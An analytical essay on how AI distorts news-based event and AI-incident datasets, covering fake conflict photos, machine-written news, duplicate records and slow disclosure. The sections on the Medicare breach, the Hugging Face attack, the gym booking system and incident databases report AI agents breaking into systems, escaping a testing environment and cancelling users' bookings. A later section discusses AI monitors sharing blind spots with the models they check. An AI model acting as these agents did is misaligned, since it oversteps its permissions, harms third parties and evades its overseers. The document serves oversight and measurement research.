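The main fields of these records cover who did what, where and when, but not why. To find protests about AI, an analyst would have to search the news stories for words such as "automation", and the count would depend on how often reporters use them. If a country has 100 labour protests every month and reporters start to mention AI in their coverage of 15 of them instead of 5, the count of protests "about AI" triples even if the protests themselves haven't changed. Layoff notices and unemployment figures may well give an earlier sign of this kind of unrest.

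Air strikes are just as hard to connect with AI. To study whether AI-assisted targeting makes wars escalate faster, a researcher would need a separate list of which armed forces use it and when they started, and armed forces have good reasons not to publish that information.

The fake strike poses a different problem because it can lead to real events. If a government threatens its neighbour over a strike that never happened, an analyst who deletes the false record of the strike should still keep the record of the threat, because the threat was real and may have raised the risk of war.

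### More events, more copies or more fabrications

Mobile phones changed how much violence reporters heard about. AI could change every term in this sum:

records = real events × share reported × records per reported event + records of fabricated events

In the hypothetical figures below, each of four changes raises the number of records from 40 to 60. The 20 fabricated records describe ten events that never happened.

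| | Real events | Share reported | Records per reported event | Fabricated records | All records | After removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 40 | 50% | 2 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| More events | 60 | 50% | 2 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| More coverage | 40 | 75% | 2 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| More copies | 40 | 50% | 3 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Fabrications | 40 | 50% | 2 | 20 | 60 | 30 |

Removing duplicates identifies the month with more copies, but the other three months still look the same. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the count, such as a fixed panel of outlets or a local monitor's list.

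AI could also push the number of events and the share reported in opposite directions. Suppose a town loses jobs to AI, and its newspaper replaces two reporters with software that rewrites press releases. Protests might double while the share reported halves, leaving the number of reported protests unchanged. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### Faked images in real newsrooms

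AI-made pictures of conflict have reached established news outlets. The best-documented case involves SalamPix, an Iranian photo agency. According to *Fact check*, an article by Baig and Kietzmann (2026) for the German broadcaster DW, SalamPix supplied the French agency Abaca Press, which passed the photos to several other agencies that supplied newsrooms. In early March 2026, the Dutch agency ANP removed roughly 1,000 Iran-related photos because it suspected that some were manipulated. The Dutch broadcaster RTL had used three AI-made images, the magazine *Der Spiegel* had used at least one, and DW found SalamPix images in its own coverage. A forensics company examined five images in the *Spiegel* case and judged three likely to be AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*.

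Most event coders read text and ignore pictures, so a fake photo would usually mislead them through its caption or the article around it. One SalamPix image came with a caption about "Armed Iranian security forces opening fire to suppress protesters" in Tehran on 8 January. That caption gives a coder an actor, an action, a target, a place and a date. But a fake picture can illustrate a real event, so an auditor would have to look for other reports of the shooting to judge whether it took place.

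Some cases involve a false claim as well as a false picture. During the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, stories spread that Iran had shot down several Israeli F-35 jets. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) reports that state television aired one of the supposed photos of wreckage. The Iranian outlets Fars News, Nour News and Shargh also published a video of a ruined Tel Aviv in which nearly all the footage was AI-generated. Software that codes Iranian news could record the claimed shootdowns as successful attacks. People invented downed aircraft long before AI, but AI makes it easy to produce fake evidence that may persuade an editor.

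In other cases the event was real and only the picture was altered or invented. The Express Tribune's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) describes an enhanced photo, published by several outlets, of a US pilot who had parachuted into Kuwait. *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* (Atkinson, 2026) identifies a fake image of wrapped bodies after a strike on an Iranian school. Neither image would necessarily change an event record, but anyone who dismissed the school strike because of the fake image would miss a real event.

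Real images have also been called fake. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* describes how social media users asked Grok, the AI tool built into X, about a real war image published by the Spanish broadcaster RTVE. For hours, Grok kept replying, wrongly, that the image was old and the media reports were a hoax. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* reports that the newspaper had to defend a photo of a crowd in Tehran against such claims. A filter that removes every disputed story would therefore remove some true ones, and an armed group could use it to hide an attack by calling the evidence fake.

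All this shows that fabrications get into the news. No one seems to have published a case where a false record in GDELT, POLECAT or ACLED was traced to an AI-made image or report, or an estimate of how many such records exist.

### Machine-written articles

The text of the news has changed too. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used a program that detects AI-written text to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published between June and September 2025.

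| Articles | Share the detector flagged as wholly or partly AI-written |
|---|---|
| All | 9.1% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| English | 8.0% |
| Other languages | 31.0% |

The figure for conflict is reassuringly low. The difference between large and small papers is less reassuring, because adding local papers to fill gaps in coverage would also add more machine-written text. The figure for other languages comes mostly from Spanish-language papers in the United States, so it is a poor guide to the press in Mali or Iran.

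Russell and colleagues found invented or unsupported claims in 41 percent of the articles labeled AI-generated, about eight times the rate in human-written news. A machine-written article may still be accurate, and some of these probably began as a reporter's own notes. The study does not separate claims that would alter an event record, such as a made-up date or place, from those that would not, such as a made-up quotation.

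Websites that exist to publish machine-written text are a bigger potential source of copies. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, had identified more than 3,000 by March 2026. The Decoder reports that the number had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to 3,000 in a year averages about 125 new sites a month, so either growth has sped up sharply or NewsGuard's new automatic detector finds sites faster than people did. The second explanation would be measurement drift in NewsGuard's count.

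NewsCatcher, which sells news data, points out that such sites can only repeat what their models learned or rephrase other outlets' articles. The rules for merging copies may miss rephrased articles. How often this happens in the main event datasets is unknown, but running the stories behind a sample of records through two detectors would be a fairly easy way to find out.

### A breach that stayed out of the news for 97 days

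Sometimes there are no reports to copy or fake. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
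| 12 August | 54 | By now OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 24 September | 97 | News outlets report the breach |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) and *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) were among the reports published on the last of these dates. Until such reports appeared, even a news-based monitor with flawless software would have recorded nothing. The first record in a dataset such as GDELT would probably have been the prime minister criticising OpenAI. It would have been correctly dated to September but would have contained nothing about June.

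The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page dates the breach to 18 June, presumably because it was still 18 June in the United States. That is the right date for a history of AI incidents, but a forecaster who uses it to test a model on past data would give the model information about the breach three months before it became public. The database also dates entries inconsistently. Its entry on a phishing campaign against Australians uses the date of the first newspaper report, 17 November 2025, although an editor's note puts the start of the campaign around July. A chart of incidents by month therefore mixes dates of events with dates of publication. Recording both dates for each incident, along with the date the entry was added, would solve the problem.

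Disclosure was also late in a case before Medicare. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, so in that case the news was the earlier source.

### Datasets of AI incidents

Two public datasets record AI incidents reported in the news. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) compares how they work.

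| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reports | A commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day | Submissions, 84 percent of them from 123 named contributors |
| Who classifies them | Language models | Human editors, mainly |
| Size in spring 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 1,460 incidents |

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how AIM identifies incidents, which involve actual harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The news service first groups articles about the same event. A small language model discards irrelevant groups, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common classification becomes the group's label. Another model uses three of the articles to write a title and summary and identify the country.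 Finally, the software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and a model checks whether any describe the same event.

The old coding errors of merging separate events and missing duplicates recur. In OECD's *AIM* listing for 1 December 2026, one record combines a test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in the UK, with a real attack on Canadian government networks. The record gives the country as the United Kingdom, and its explanation treats the simulated breach as actual harm. A count of attacks by country would therefore include one in Britain that never happened. A separate record of the same date appears to describe the same Canadian attack.

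Details can also change from one report to another. In August 2026 an AI assistant tampered with a Melbourne gym's booking system. According to the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), the assistant cancelled another customer's reservation. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cybersecurity agency, writes that the assistant removed a customer from a waiting list, which is a smaller harm.

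Some duplicates arise because AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events, and news of a breach often continues for weeks. On 28 July 2026 AIM had two records of OpenAI's models breaking into the AI company Hugging Face: OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) and OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had published a notice about the breach four days earlier. Combining datasets makes the problem worse. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pools 9,705 records from AIM, AIID and a third collection without removing incidents that appear in more than one.

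Coverage of AI incidents is uneven. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AIID's reports are almost all in English, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The number of reports attached to an AIID incident is not a usable measure of attention, because a single enthusiastic contributor often submits many of them.

Mengesha and colleagues describe an incident's route into a database as a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and then whoever runs the database has to pick up the report and judge it relevant. If each of these six filters let through 80 percent of the incidents that reached it, only 0.8⁶, or 26 percent, would enter the database. The Medicare breach took up to 54 days to pass the first few filters, and most of the next six weeks went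 by before it was disclosed.

Rising totals are therefore hard to interpret. TIME reports that AIID's count for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024, and attributes part of the rise to media attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects newspapers to ignore AI failures as they become routine, which would lower the count, and suspects that this effect is the larger one. Measuring incidents as a share of AI news does not resolve the question. The OECD observes that this share has fallen, but a surge in news about product launches would also lower it.

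The measured growth in AI incidents can depend on whether analysts count database entries or the cases those entries describe. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries described two cases, while the 2025 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few summarised a whole pattern of harm. The increase was therefore sixfold in entries but at least five-thousandfold in cases. Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and the amount of AI use separately, and not claiming a trend when the evidence is too weak.

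Hazards are even less suitable for forecasting. AIM's December list includes a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could cause asset prices to collapse, and a central bank's warning about cyberattacks. Because such warnings fit the OECD's definition of a hazard, the hazard count depends partly on how often people give speeches about AI, and so would any prediction of unrest based on it.

### Using AI to monitor AI

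The best argument for automated monitors is their range. AIM's records for 1 December include events in South Korea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Denmark, which a small group of mostly English-reading volunteers might easily miss. AIID has also experimented with language models. Its editors explain on the AI Incident Database site that they expect more incidents than people can classify, and that they want to recode old entries when categories change. Speed is a weaker argument for AIM, which processes events one to four days old and is therefore much slower than GDELT.

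However, a monitor may share errors with its sources. The Grok episode is the clearest example, because people used an AI tool to check a report and it misled them. A language model might also accept an invented detail because a similar model wrote it, though nobody seems to have tested this on event data. AIM also uses OpenAI's models to classify stories about OpenAI's own agents. Its records of the Hugging Face breach are unflattering to the company, but a blind spot in one model would still affect every country and language at once.

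Operators can measure how much the errors of two developers' models overlap by having both models code a sample that people have also coded. As with two news sources, the second model helps only if it misses different incidents from the first. Until someone publishes such a test, using an AI monitor to find reports for human review is easier to justify than using it to confirm them.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

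The SalamPix case is good evidence for recording where each report originated. The four agencies that offered its photos, in two countries, all had the same supplier, so one source could look like several. Once the supplier was known, ANP could remove its photos in bulk, and other agencies could send "kill notices" telling clients to stop using them. This is not possible with event datasets that store only the final web link. If they also stored the agency or photographer credited in the story, an operator could find every record that depended on a discredited source and rerun the forecast without them. This works only where outlets name their suppliers, and content farms generally have no reason to.

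Data from outside the news can help if it comes directly from whoever collected it. During the Iran war, an AI-manipulated satellite picture of a US base in Bahrain drew millions of views. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that researchers exposed it by comparing it with an older Google Earth image in which the same cars stood in the same places. This check depended on an archive of genuine images, which are not always available. The Decoder reported that real satellite imagery was disappearing from public view during that war. For acts by AI agents, the equivalent is a server log, but a log helps only if someone examines it. Services Australia began investigating only after OpenAI's email arrived.

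Mandatory reporting would address the cases that never reach the news, but Mengesha and colleagues found that existing rules are narrow. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving certain systems, but nobody has to combine or publish them. California's law covers a few developers and does not require public disclosure, and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, is similar. A conflict-warning team would see little of what companies report under these laws. Australia had no such law when the Medicare breach happened.

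A legal deadline might have shortened the 29 or more days between OpenAI documenting the breach and sending its email. It could have done little to shorten the 54 days before that, unless the law also required companies to check what their agents had done. OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack for a week, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. These records would help establish what happened, but only after someone had noticed the incident.

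### Automated reactions to false signals

A false record does more harm when software acts on it before anyone reads the story. There seems to be no documented case of a false event record triggering an automatic political or military response. The nearest example is a rumour in late November 2026 that an AI lab had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. Companies reviewed their security, experts found no evidence of a breach, and AIM filed the episode as a hazard. The example is not an exact match, because people rather than software reacted to the rumour, and the AIM entry makes clear that nothing had been broken. Even so, the episode would have raised the total in any program that only counted hazards.

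Two monitoring systems could also react to each other. For example, a fake report of a border clash could lead one country's system to raise its alert level, and ten newspapers might cover the alert. If a neighbour's system codes these stories as threats and raises its own alert level, the first system may record that increase as a mobilisation. Both systems would then have accurate records of the other's response to a clash that never happened. Excluding stories about alerts from the counts that trigger alerts would break this loop, but it would also discard some genuine warnings.

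A delay before automated action gives people time to expose a fake, but the time they need varies widely. Grok's error about the RTVE image lasted for hours, so a day's wait might have been enough. The SalamPix picture of the January shooting circulated for about two months before news agencies began withdrawing the supplier's photos, so no practical delay would have been long enough.

Waiting can also increase losses when an emergency is real. Suppose an aid agency receives ten alerts, each calling for a $2 million evacuation, and four are based on fabricated reports. If waiting a day exposes two of the four, the agency saves $4 million. The wait is worthwhile only if it adds less than about $670,000 to the expected loss in each of the six real emergencies, and it would probably add more than that for staff a few kilometres from the fighting. The agency could instead automate only cheap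 responses, such as booking vehicles, and have a person check where the reports came from before ordering an evacuation.
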